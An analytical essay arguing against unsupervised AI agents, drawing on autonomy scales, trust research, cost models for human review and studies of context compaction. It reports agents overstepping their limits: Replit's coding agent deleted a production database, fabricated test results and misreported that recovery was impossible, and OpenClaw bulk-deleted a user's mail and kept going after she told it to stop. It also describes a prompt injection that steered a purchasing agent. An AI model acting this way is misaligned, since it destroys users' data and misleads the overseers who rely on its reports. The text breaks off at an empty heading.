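# Whether AI agents with unreliable memory and judgement should be given full autonomy

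## What full autonomy means, and what trusting an agent with it involves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as produce text. For example, it can open a spreadsheet, change it and email it to someone. Companies now sell agents for programming, research and office work, and some of these agents complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours. The same agents can lose an instruction partway through a task, do more than they were asked, and report success when they have failed. Some developers have begun to make less supervision the default, so whether to let such agents act without supervision has become a practical question.

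The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. OpenAI's definition assumes independence, which is awkward when the question is how much independence to allow. The word is more useful if it covers any model running in a loop with tools, however closely people supervise it.

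### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and continues it. It cannot open a mailbox or save a file on its own, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does that for it. The model can call certain functions by name, such as "run this command" or "move this message", and these are known as tools. *SkVM* (2026) describes the harness as a framework between the model and the operating environment that registers the tools, carries out the calls to them and controls how much of the conversation the model receives.

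Writers disagree about what else belongs to a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it as a context-management system, meant to give the model the text it needs at each step and nothing misleading. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. The second definition is more useful for thinking about supervision, because the control mechanisms let a person intervene. A requirement that someone approve each deletion can be ordinary code in the harness, and as long as the agent cannot edit that code, nothing the model writes can bypass it. If the user only types "ask me before deleting", the instruction is just part of the text the model continues, and the model may not follow it.

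*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its built-in instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model responds without requesting a tool call, which ends the turn.

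Codex sends the conversation again with every request, so the agent's working memory of a task is whatever text the prompt contains. The prompt must fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the small units into which software cuts text) that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks the conversation after every tool result and, if it has passed a threshold, replaces the earlier part with a short summary. The loop in that harness ends when the model delivers an answer instead of calling a tool, and no separate step confirms that the work is finished.

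For example, the owner of a mailbox with 4,000 messages might write, "Sort my inbox, file the receipts, flag whatever needs an answer this week, and do not delete anything until I confirm." The last clause is a standing rule, an instruction that applies throughout the task. The harness puts the request into a prompt along with the tools for searching, reading, moving and deleting mail. The model might first request a list of the newest hundred messages, which the harness fetches from the mail server and appends to the prompt. The model might then request the full text of a message with an unclear subject line, and next request that the harness move that message to a folder called Receipts. This loop continues until the model produces something like "Your inbox is sorted."

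If each message is 250 tokens long, reading all of them takes a million tokens. With a 200,000-token context window, the harness will have to compact the conversation several times before the job is done. The rule about deletion will still be in the prompt by then only if the summaries have kept it.

Some of these steps are easier to undo than others. A receipt moved to the wrong folder takes its owner a minute to put back, but a permanent deletion or a reply to a client may be impossible to reverse. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, makes a similar distinction. The harness takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but it can't do this for actions on remote systems such as databases. The same limit applies to a mailbox on a server, which is also a remote system.

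### Capability, autonomy and authority

When people call an agent "powerful", they tend to conflate its capability, autonomy and authority. The mail agent's capability is what it can do when it succeeds. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving. Its authority is what its permissions and access allow it to do.

Capability, autonomy and authority can each change without the others. If the owner switches to a better model that can tell invoices from advertisements made to look like invoices, and leaves every setting alone, the agent becomes more capable but still has the same tools and waits for the same approvals. If the owner keeps the model and the mailbox password but turns off the approval prompt for deletions, only the agent's autonomy increases. If an agent that already runs without approvals can read and label mail, and the owner also lets it send and delete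 mail, only its authority increases, but its mistakes can now affect other people.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's main thesis in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. They argue that the developer decides how much autonomy an agent has, and that greater capability does not automatically increase it. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools available to the agent. An agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has little agency and a great deal of autonomy.

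Authority is close to their notion of agency, except that it includes permission, and an agent can have access without permission. If the mailbox owner forbids deletion in the request but hands over a password that allows it, only the agent's adherence to the instruction prevents it from deleting mail.

### What people mean by "full autonomy"

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by which of five roles is left to the user. Their running example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, but the roles also apply easily to the inbox.

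| Level | Role of the user | How the inbox gets sorted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner sorts; the agent suggests a folder when the owner wants a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and agent divide the messages, and the owner can take over the agent's share at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the sorting, and consults the owner about preferences, such as whether newsletters count as clutter |
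| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a sign-off on deletions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sorts, deletes and replies; the owner can read the log or switch the whole thing off |

The user of a Level 5 agent cannot correct it or answer its questions, and can control it only with an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions where a developer can show that human intervention makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and nothing it does reaches the outside world.

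Their proposed test fits their thesis less well than the levels do. It runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes some threshold of success, and assigns the level from the amount of help it needed. A stronger model in the same harness would need less help and get a higher level without any redesign, which means the assigned level depends partly on capability. The five roles still work as a description of what a person is in a position to do.

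*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how far the model's output determines what the program does. At the lowest level, a simple processor, the program prints the output and carries on regardless. At the next level, a router uses the output to select one of two paths. In a tool call, the model selects a function and its inputs, and in a multi-step agent it also determines whether the loop continues. The highest level is a fully autonomous agent, defined as a system able to write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and colleagues oppose building one because, they argue, the risks to people grow as users cede control.

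The two scales can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. A coding agent that writes its own scripts but needs a person's approval to run each one is at or near the top of Mitchell's scale and no higher than level 4 on Feng's. A mail agent that has four fixed tools and can't write code is only a multi-step agent on Mitchell's scale, but it would be at level 5 on Feng's if it ran every night with no way for anyone to intervene.

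Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, start from the older idea of autonomy as self-government. They adopt three levels of autonomy from Zeigler (1990): achieving objectives set by someone else, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. They define full autonomy as operating at the third level without responsible human oversight.

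Current coding agents already meet Mitchell's criterion, or very nearly. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from a terminal, and it routinely writes and runs scripts. The only doubt is whether it acts "beyond predefined constraints". Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a bypass mode that drops nearly all requests for approval but still enforces a user's explicit rules against particular tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

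Claude Code falls short of Feng's level 5, at least on its strict wording, because a user at the keyboard can interrupt it at any point, correct it and let it continue. Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most of its plans in August 2026 and has since extended to all of them for sessions in the terminal, moves the user some way towards the observer's role. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, and the harness returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Anthropic says one customer, Nuro, runs research agents this way overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning. An engineer could in principle intervene during the night, but is probably asleep and so in practice is at most an observer.

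Coding agents do not set their own objectives in the sense Adewumi and colleagues mean. A person supplies the task, and the agent picks intermediate aims, such as finding the right file or getting a test to pass. Adewumi and colleagues might disagree, since they cite work that, as they read it, caught frontier models modifying the goals people had given them. But developers sell coding agents to carry out instructions, so modifying those goals would be a malfunction.

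None of the three definitions quite fits the question of supervision. Defining full autonomy by whether an agent writes code leaves out agents that can do serious harm without it. Feng's level 5 depends on which controls the developer built, but a control matters only if somebody is there to use it. Requiring an agent to choose its own objectives is too strict, because an agent can wipe a mailbox while following its owner's instruction. Adewumi and colleagues concede something similar about weapons, where they regard an agent at Zeigler's second level, without oversight, as enough of a threat to humanity.

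The most useful definition is therefore that an agent has full autonomy when it carries out a whole task or role without anyone approving its actions, watching it closely enough to intervene in time, or checking the results before they take effect.

Under this definition, an off-switch does not count as supervision if no one is awake to press it. A classifier does not count either, because it is not a person, though Feng and colleagues would allow another AI system to fill the user's role. A classifier may well catch more than a bored person does, but only evidence can settle that. The definition applies to each action separately. Nuro's overnight agents do not have full autonomy over the code they write, because an engineer reviews it in the morning. They would have full autonomy over any command that changed an outside system during the night, because it would take effect before anyone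 looked.

### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

Handing over a task on those terms is an act of trust in roughly the sense the philosopher Annette Baier described. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) begins with the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about. Baier cannot watch her stamp collection at all times or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she has to leave them with other people, presumably people she trusts. *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, adds that trusting people includes believing in their goodwill and competence. That belief makes us willing to give them discretionary powers over things that matter to us, which leaves us vulnerable. She also described trusting as a willingness not to control and monitor the trusted party, which is close to a description of full autonomy from the owner's side.

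Trusting an agent differs from relying on a tool because the agent has discretion. A mail filter that moves every message from one shop into one folder has none, because its owner made the decision when writing the rule and relies on the filter only to apply it. An agent told to "clear out what I no longer need" has to decide what "need" covers, including whether a two-year-old thread with a lawyer is clutter. This requires judgement, the ability to choose well where instructions are silent, conflict or do not fit the case. It also requires self-monitoring, the ability to notice its own errors and doubts and to stop, ask or report accordingly. The wider the agent's discretion, the harder it is to say afterwards that the agent exceeded it.

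Baier's account of trust may not strictly apply to AI agents, but its competence half is enough to raise the problem of an agent with poor memory and judgement. Philosophers commonly say that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed, and betrayal seems to require a mind that could have had goodwill towards the person betrayed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents are not known to have mental states of the kind that philosophical accounts of agency invoke, so perhaps people only ever rely on them. Either way, the mailbox owner has handed over discretion and is exposed to the consequences of the agent's mistakes, whether its goodwill is certain or the idea of goodwill doesn't apply to it.

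Trust of this kind can be too high or too low. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, distinguish misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, when they reject its capabilities. They add that there are often many degrees of reliance between full use and none. They argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand a system completely. People who use language models are ordinarily in this position. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe the ideal as calibrated trust, which corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

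Trust in an agent is warranted when it matches the reliability the agent has demonstrated on the kind of task in question. If an agent has filed a thousand receipts in the right folder, that is good evidence that it can file receipts, but hardly any evidence about which messages it would delete, and none about the tone of its replies to clients.

Even a record with no errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. Suppose the agent has chosen 300 messages for deletion under supervision and the owner has agreed with every choice. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 cases. At that rate, the agent would make 40 wrong decisions across the 4,000 messages in the inbox. To rule out an error rate above one in a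 thousand with the same confidence, the owner would need about 3,000 cases without an error, and they would have to resemble the cases still to come.

Few users keep any such record. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when a person needed to take over. Others hesitated to prompt the agent because they could not tell how far it would go, which the researchers called "prompt gambling".

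An agent's record also goes out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate be renewed whenever the agent's specifications or environment change. The same reasoning applies to any user, with or without a certificate. A record of 300 supervised deletions demonstrates the reliability of a particular model, harness and set of tools, and a vendor can replace the model or change the default permissions in an ordinary software update.

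## The argument against unsupervised delegation

An owner is entitled to trust an agent only as far as its record supports, and most agents have a short record or none. The argument against letting them act unsupervised goes from that lack of evidence to a conclusion about what owners should do:

1. Agents do not reliably retain their instructions.
2. They do not reliably judge the cases that their instructions miss.
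3. They do not reliably notice when they have failed in either way.
4. Some of the resulting harms are irreversible.
5. Supervision would prevent enough of those harms to repay its cost.

So full autonomy is at present unwarranted where such harms are possible.

### What would refute the premises

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about current agents. The argument needs only one of the two failures, lost instructions or poor judgement, to be common, so a vendor that completely solved the memory problem would still have to show that its agent chooses well in situations its instructions don't cover. Premise 3, about noticing, matters more than the other two. If a mail agent lost the rule against deleting but noticed the gap and stopped to ask, its owner would spend a minute answering instead of losing mail.

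The basis for premise 1 is that a standing rule survives compaction only if the summaries keep it. Refuting the premise would take thousands of sessions without a breach, each long enough to force several compactions, with a standing rule at the start and an occasion to break it near the end. Fewer sessions could miss a low breach rate, just as 300 faultless deletions still left room for a 1% error rate.

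A test of premise 2 would need cases that no instruction covers, and the owner's verdict afterwards on what the agent did. Asking a model what it would do is not enough. *DelegationBench* (2026) had models judge whether to go ahead with a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and also had them carry out tasks with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

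Premise 3 would fail if agents' own reports of trouble matched what an independent check found. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2025 in which the two did not match. A Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. It had earlier fabricated data and test results. One incident can't show how often this happens, and this one is a poor example of irreversible harm because recovery was possible.

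Premise 4, that some harms are irreversible, is hard to dispute in general, because nobody can unsend a confidential document. But an owner can make the premise false for a particular deployment by having the agent work on a copy, holding outgoing mail for a day, or keeping backups the agent can't access. Premise 4 is probably the easiest to attack, since doing so doesn't require improving the agent.

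Premise 5 depends partly on facts and partly on what the owner values. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch and how long they take, but the owner decides how bad it would be to lose a client's goodwill. The premise would fail if reviewers caught very little, or if their time cost more than the harm they prevented.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, come close to denying premise 5, although they regard human oversight as critical. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, because people stop reading prompts closely after approving many of them, and lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. They propose redesigning supervision, for instance by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's.

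If such redesigns failed, premise 5 would fail too, but it would not follow that agents should have full autonomy. If nobody can catch an agent's errors, that may be a reason to narrow its authority or not to give it the task at all.

### Broader cases against full autonomy

Several writers reach a similar conclusion through different arguments. The 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, revised that October, examines how ceding more control to an agent affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety, equity and efficiency. They find that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy. For example, an agent given access to its owner's bank account for shopping could also drain the account. They also find that more autonomy can increase or reduce efficiency, depending on how accurate the system is.

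"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and it favours systems with partial autonomy. Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

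The false alarm is good support for premises 4 and 5, since a human check prevented harm that would have been irreversible. But showing that risk rises with the control ceded is not enough to show that control should not be ceded, because the added benefit may exceed the added risk. People reasonably drive even though every mile adds to their risk of an accident. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomy could bring more assistance and, with accurate systems, more efficiency. They may be right that partial autonomy provides most of that benefit, but that would need evidence for the task in question.

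Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments. The first is that a system able to replace its assigned goal might adopt one that threatens humanity. Seven more concern misaligned values, such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well in training in ways the designers did not intend). The remaining four are about security, job losses, blind trust and the growing number of AI incidents.

The incident argument is weak as it stands. It relies on OECD figures in which incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after February 2023. These are counts of incidents that reputable media reported, and AI use and press interest in AI both grew enormously over the same months. The count would probably have risen even if each use had become somewhat safer.

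Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One, based on Kant's view of autonomy, is that truly autonomous AI would be ethical. They reply that humans are autonomous and have still waged wars for generations. Some philosophers hold that full autonomy is unattainable because no system could rationally change its own final goal. Adewumi and colleagues answer that reconsidering one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence, and that experiments suggest AI systems can do it. A third proposal is to make AI friendly from the start. They reply that developers already try to do this, and that the training methods used have produced flattery and reward hacking. To the hope that agents will cooperate with people, they similarly reply that an agent able to change its goals could abandon the goal of cooperating.

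Adewumi and colleagues report that Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles cut harmful outputs by 95%, but argue that developers' safety measures like this still do not guarantee safety. They are right, but no arrangement involving people guarantees safety either, so the lack of a guarantee cannot by itself settle whether agents should have full autonomy.

The counterargument most relevant to delegation is that human involvement slows progress. They answer that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value. They would keep oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable, because it is humane and gives workers time to learn new skills. This reasoning is little help to an owner deciding whether to stay up to approve an agent's actions. The narrower argument at least includes a premise about whether the supervision is worthwhile.

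An opinion piece in IPS Journal makes a case that has even less to do with memory and judgement. It favours AI that advises people over AI that acts for them, partly because people learn by making decisions and partly because of how agents might negotiate. A company could train its agent never to compromise, and two such agents would bring every negotiation close to breakdown. A more reliable agent would make this problem worse because it would follow its instructions without exception.

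Unlike all of these, the argument from memory and judgement could stop applying if agents improved. Its conclusion is limited to agents "at present", whereas Adewumi and colleagues explicitly reject any time limit on their position. It also doesn't depend on claims about an agent's goals, superintelligence or employment, so someone who thinks the existential worries are fanciful could still accept it. Anyone who shares those worries would have reason to oppose full autonomy even if every agent had a perfect memory.

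### When review pays for itself

The five premises describe facts, but the conclusion is about what an owner should do. The link between them is the assumption that the owner should choose the arrangement with the best expected outcome.

Let *g* be the value of having the task done, after paying for the agent, with zero as the value of leaving it undone. The agent makes a harmful error with probability *q*, and the error costs *H*. Unsupervised delegation is then worth

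*g* − *qH*.

Now add a person who reviews the work before it takes effect, at a cost of *c*, and who catches a share *d* of the harmful errors. The chance that an error gets through falls to *q*(1 − *d*), and supervised delegation is worth

*g* − *c* − *q*(1 − *d*)*H*.

Subtracting the unsupervised value from the supervised one leaves *qdH* − *c*. Review pays when *qdH*, the expected harm it prevents, exceeds *c*.

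In a hypothetical case, a task is worth $80, the agent makes a harmful error 2% of the time, each error costs $5,000, and a $20 review catches 60% of errors. The expected value of unsupervised delegation is $80 − 0.02 × $5,000 = −$20. With supervision, it is $80 − $20 − 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $20. The review costs $20 and prevents $60 of expected harm.

The table changes only the error rate and keeps the other invented figures.

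| Chance of a harmful error | Unsupervised | Supervised | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $55 | $50 | Leave the agent alone |
| 1% | $30 | $40 | Review |
| 2% | −$20 | $20 | Review |
| 4% | −$120 | −$20 | Do not delegate |

With these figures, review saves more than it costs once the error rate exceeds about 0.67%, or one task in 150. Unsupervised delegation loses money only above 1.6%. Between those two rates, an unsupervised agent is profitable but less profitable than a reviewed one, so a record of past profit does not answer the argument for review.

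Experience can also mislead an owner whose agent is losing money on average. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of completing thirty tasks without a harmful error is about 55%, if errors are independent. More than half of such owners would see thirty successes worth $80 each and understandably conclude that spending $20 on review is wasteful.

Premise 4 affects the calculation through *H*. If the owner could undo the same mistake for $100, review would prevent only $1.20 of expected harm per task, so it would not be worth its $20 cost.

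### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single task, but agents repeat tasks, and their errors tend to cluster. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One vendor's catalogue page contains text telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They say a clerk who misread the page would make one bad order. A clerk may also misread a price list for a month, but an agent places orders faster, and the planted text affects every order that draws on the page.

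Correlation of this kind doesn't change the average loss, but it makes losses rarer and larger. Suppose forty tasks each have a 2% chance of a $5,000 error. The expected total loss is $4,000 whether the errors are independent or always occur together. If they are independent, the owner has a 55% chance of at least one error and will very rarely see more than a few. If they always occur together, the owner has a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing $200,000. The difference may not matter to a large company, but a $200,000 loss could bankrupt a small one.

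One error may also make the next more likely, in which case *q* is not fixed. Yan and colleagues studied records of coding agents and of agents doing multi-step tasks under competing constraints. In both, statistical models that included earlier errors predicted later ones better than matched models that left them out. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the labels on the coding errors are provisional. Better prediction does not prove that one error causes another, because an unusually hard session would also produce a cluster of errors.

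An experiment they cite provides more direct evidence. Inserting wrong earlier steps into a model's context lowered its accuracy on later steps, though not in the versions tested that reasoned at length before answering. When one error makes others more likely, the formula understates the value of review, because catching the first error also prevents some later ones.

Darapaneni and colleagues put this spreading of errors into a formula of their own. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* the strength of the spread, the expected cost per action is

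*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

Unlike the simpler formula, this one assumes that a reviewer catches everything. When errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the cheapest policy is to review all actions if *h* exceeds the review cost *c*, and none otherwise. When errors spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), as long as that falls between zero and one. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is 80% of *c*, the owner should leave only about 8% of actions unreviewed.

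Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that when the harm per action is below the review cost, some autonomy is worthwhile but full autonomy is not. Their formula does not quite support this. When *β* is 1.5 and *h* is below a quarter of the review cost, the formula gives a value above one, which makes reviewing nothing the lowest-cost policy. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real deployment, so the formula shows how the best level of autonomy depends on them, but not what that level is for any actual agent.

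Harm to other people is easy to leave out of *H*. Suppose the owner bears $500 of the $5,000 loss and a client bears the rest. Review costs $20 and prevents $60 of expected harm, but only $6 of that harm would fall on the owner, so an owner who counts only personal losses skips the review. Whether delegation is warranted surely depends on the $60, but the owner has a reason to use the $6 unless the law or a contract makes the owner liable for the client's loss.

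Expected cost is a poor guide when an agent could cause very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost, $100, as a 2% chance of losing $5,000, but few owners would treat the two alike, because most could not survive the larger loss. They also could not establish the probability by watching the agent, since showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free cases. The expected cost would therefore be based on a guess, and nobody should rely on it. It makes more sense to withhold the authority that makes the loss possible.

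### People also forget and misjudge

A natural objection is that the argument would also rule out leaving human workers unsupervised. They too forget instructions, misjudge unusual cases and fail to notice their mistakes, and some of the harm they do is permanent, yet employers leave them alone for hours.

Employers do supervise people where mistakes have serious consequences. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that societies have spent millennia building safeguards against common human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people err when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one.

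These safeguards may not carry over to AI agents. Schneier and Sanders observe that someone who makes mistakes in calculus is also likely to answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus, whereas a language model's errors do not cluster by topic and come with no sign of ignorance. When a colleague admits to being unsure, the reviewer knows where to look. Schneier and Sanders were writing in January 2025 and the models have changed since, but this difference explains why premise 3 matters so much in the comparison.

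An employee who wipes a client's records may lose their job, and knowing this makes people careful. Darapaneni and colleagues note that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay, the standard way of aligning a manager with shareholders, does not work on it. That leaves monitoring and built-in limits. A court could still hold the company that deployed the agent responsible, though Darapaneni and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the many parties involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week experiment that documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents, also leaves open who is responsible. Even a clear liability rule would mostly compensate victims after the harm, unless it led the company to supervise more.

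People also learn from their mistakes. An agent without stored records of earlier sessions starts each task without knowing what went wrong before, so "mistakes are repeated", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. This difference is not permanent, because a harness can save notes between sessions and a developer can retrain the model.

Many agents are copies of one another, and this seems to be the hardest difference between them and people to remove. If one accountant misunderstands a tax rule, another may well have it right, but thousands of businesses that use the same model in the same harness are likely to get the same error. A second copy used as a reviewer may make that error too. One correction can reach every copy, but only after somebody notices the error, and by then the agents may have taken the same irreversible action in many places.

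This argument favours supervised agents over unsupervised ones, but it does not imply that agents are worse workers than people. If an agent made half as many harmful errors as the clerk it replaced, an owner who could supervise neither should prefer the agent. Review is worthwhile for either worker whenever the harm it prevents outweighs the effort and expense, and the clerk, with the higher error rate, may need it more.

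### Whether only some tasks need supervision

The five premises show only that some tasks need supervision, and the conclusion applies only where irreversible harms are possible. The argument gives no reason to supervise an agent that only drafts summaries in a folder nobody else reads.

Writers on managing agents set roughly the same limits on autonomy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people still review irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or low-confidence ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules in advance rather than approving every action. It proposes that an agent act freely within a defined boundary, ask at the edge, and escalate or do nothing outside it. The agent would need more confidence to take more severe actions alone.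 Schneier and Sanders likewise want to confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its actual abilities, taking into account the consequences of mistakes.

The concession is limited because full autonomy applies to a whole task or role, and most useful roles include some irreversible actions. Looking after a mailbox is mostly filing, but it also involves deleting messages and replying to clients. If those two actions need review, the agent does not have full autonomy over the mailbox, even if it can file messages without review.

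Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, premises 2 and 3 apply again, since an agent that misjudges a message may also misjudge whether to ask about it. The harness can instead hold every deletion for approval, which requires no judgement from the agent. But this also delays hundreds of deletions that nobody would have minded, and each one takes some of the reviewer's time and attention.

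## What agents remember and what they lose

Premise 1, that agents do not reliably retain their instructions, is hard to assess as a single claim. An agent's information can be stored in four places, and whether the agent retains an instruction depends mostly on where that instruction is stored.

### Where an agent's information sits

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it learned before anyone used it, including English, Python, what a receipt looks like, and a fairly firm tendency to refuse requests for other people's social security numbers. Developers do not normally change the weights between tasks, so the weights don't retain what the mailbox owner types. The context window holds the current session. Files and databases hold whatever the agent or anyone else has saved, and the agent can reread them if something prompts it to. Some harnesses also keep notes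 from earlier sessions, search them when a new task begins, and copy what seems relevant into the prompt.

A saved file or note affects the agent's next action only after the harness has put its text into the prompt.

The kind of information also matters. The mail agent needs facts, such as a client's new address, and a record of its progress, such as having sorted 1,900 of the 4,000 messages. It also needs the standing rule against deleting anything before the owner confirms.

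An agent that loses track of its progress can usually recover easily. The receipts are still in the Receipts folder, so the agent can list the folder and work out where it stopped. It can look up many facts again too. But the rule against deletion may exist only in the prompt. If the agent loses that rule, it is unlikely to notice, because nothing in the mailbox records the rule and the sorting goes on just as smoothly without it.

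### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, whose code is public, compacts a session. When the session crosses a threshold somewhat below the size of the context window, the harness sends the model the entire conversation with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. The summary then replaces the conversation in all later requests. If the session fills up again, the next summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since. After compacting, Codex warns the user that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to ...".

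Other harnesses vary the procedure. Claude Code first shortens bulky tool outputs and summarises only if that does not free enough space. Some tools never summarise and keep only the most recent messages, so they always lose instructions from the start of a long session.

The full transcript usually stays on disk, but deployed agents carry on from the summary because going back to the transcript would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing time. The harness would have to do this again for every new query.

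The summary also has to be written before anyone knows what it will be needed for. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game in which one player sends a message of limited length, and the other then receives a question to answer from it. They prove that the shortest summary from which a set of questions can be answered at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message in a standard problem of communication theory, so better prompting cannot make it any shorter. In a case study, they gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether particular items were in the set. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses, and substantially worse than those from a simple data structure of the same size.

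That limit matters for long lists of facts, which an agent should keep in a file anyway, but it hardly matters for standing rules. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" takes about ten tokens, which fits easily in a summary of several thousand. When a rule that short disappears, the usual reason must be that the model left it out of the summary.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted about losing control of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers with access to their mail and calendar (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting mail in bulk. It deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys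 to her emails*. Her screenshots show her typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about two minutes while the commands kept running. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she said afterwards that she might have missed one and had not figured that part out. A leftover instruction of that kind would push the agent toward the same behavior as a missing rule would. Windows Central reports that the agent later admitted violating her instructions, but by then her complaints were in the conversation, so the admission is weak evidence of what was in the prompt when the deletions began.

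A lost rule also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. The model may not have received them yet. In the standard loop Tirmazi and colleagues set out, the harness takes in user messages between turns, so hers may have had to wait for the current turn to end.

Yue called it a rookie mistake. The workflow had worked on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and she had become overconfident. According to Fortune (2026), she then ran the agent on her whole inbox with the same "check with me" prompts she had used for the pilot. Those weeks were good evidence of how the agent behaved in short sessions, but if the toy inbox never filled the context window, they gave no evidence of what would happen after compaction.

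In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tools to list, read and delete mail, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterwards.

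The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the other 75. One summary dropped the rule and redescribed the job as deleting promotional mail and spam. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue" each, so they carry less information than 100 unrelated sessions would. The results still make Yue's account plausible, but they can't confirm what happened on her computer.

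### What summaries leave out

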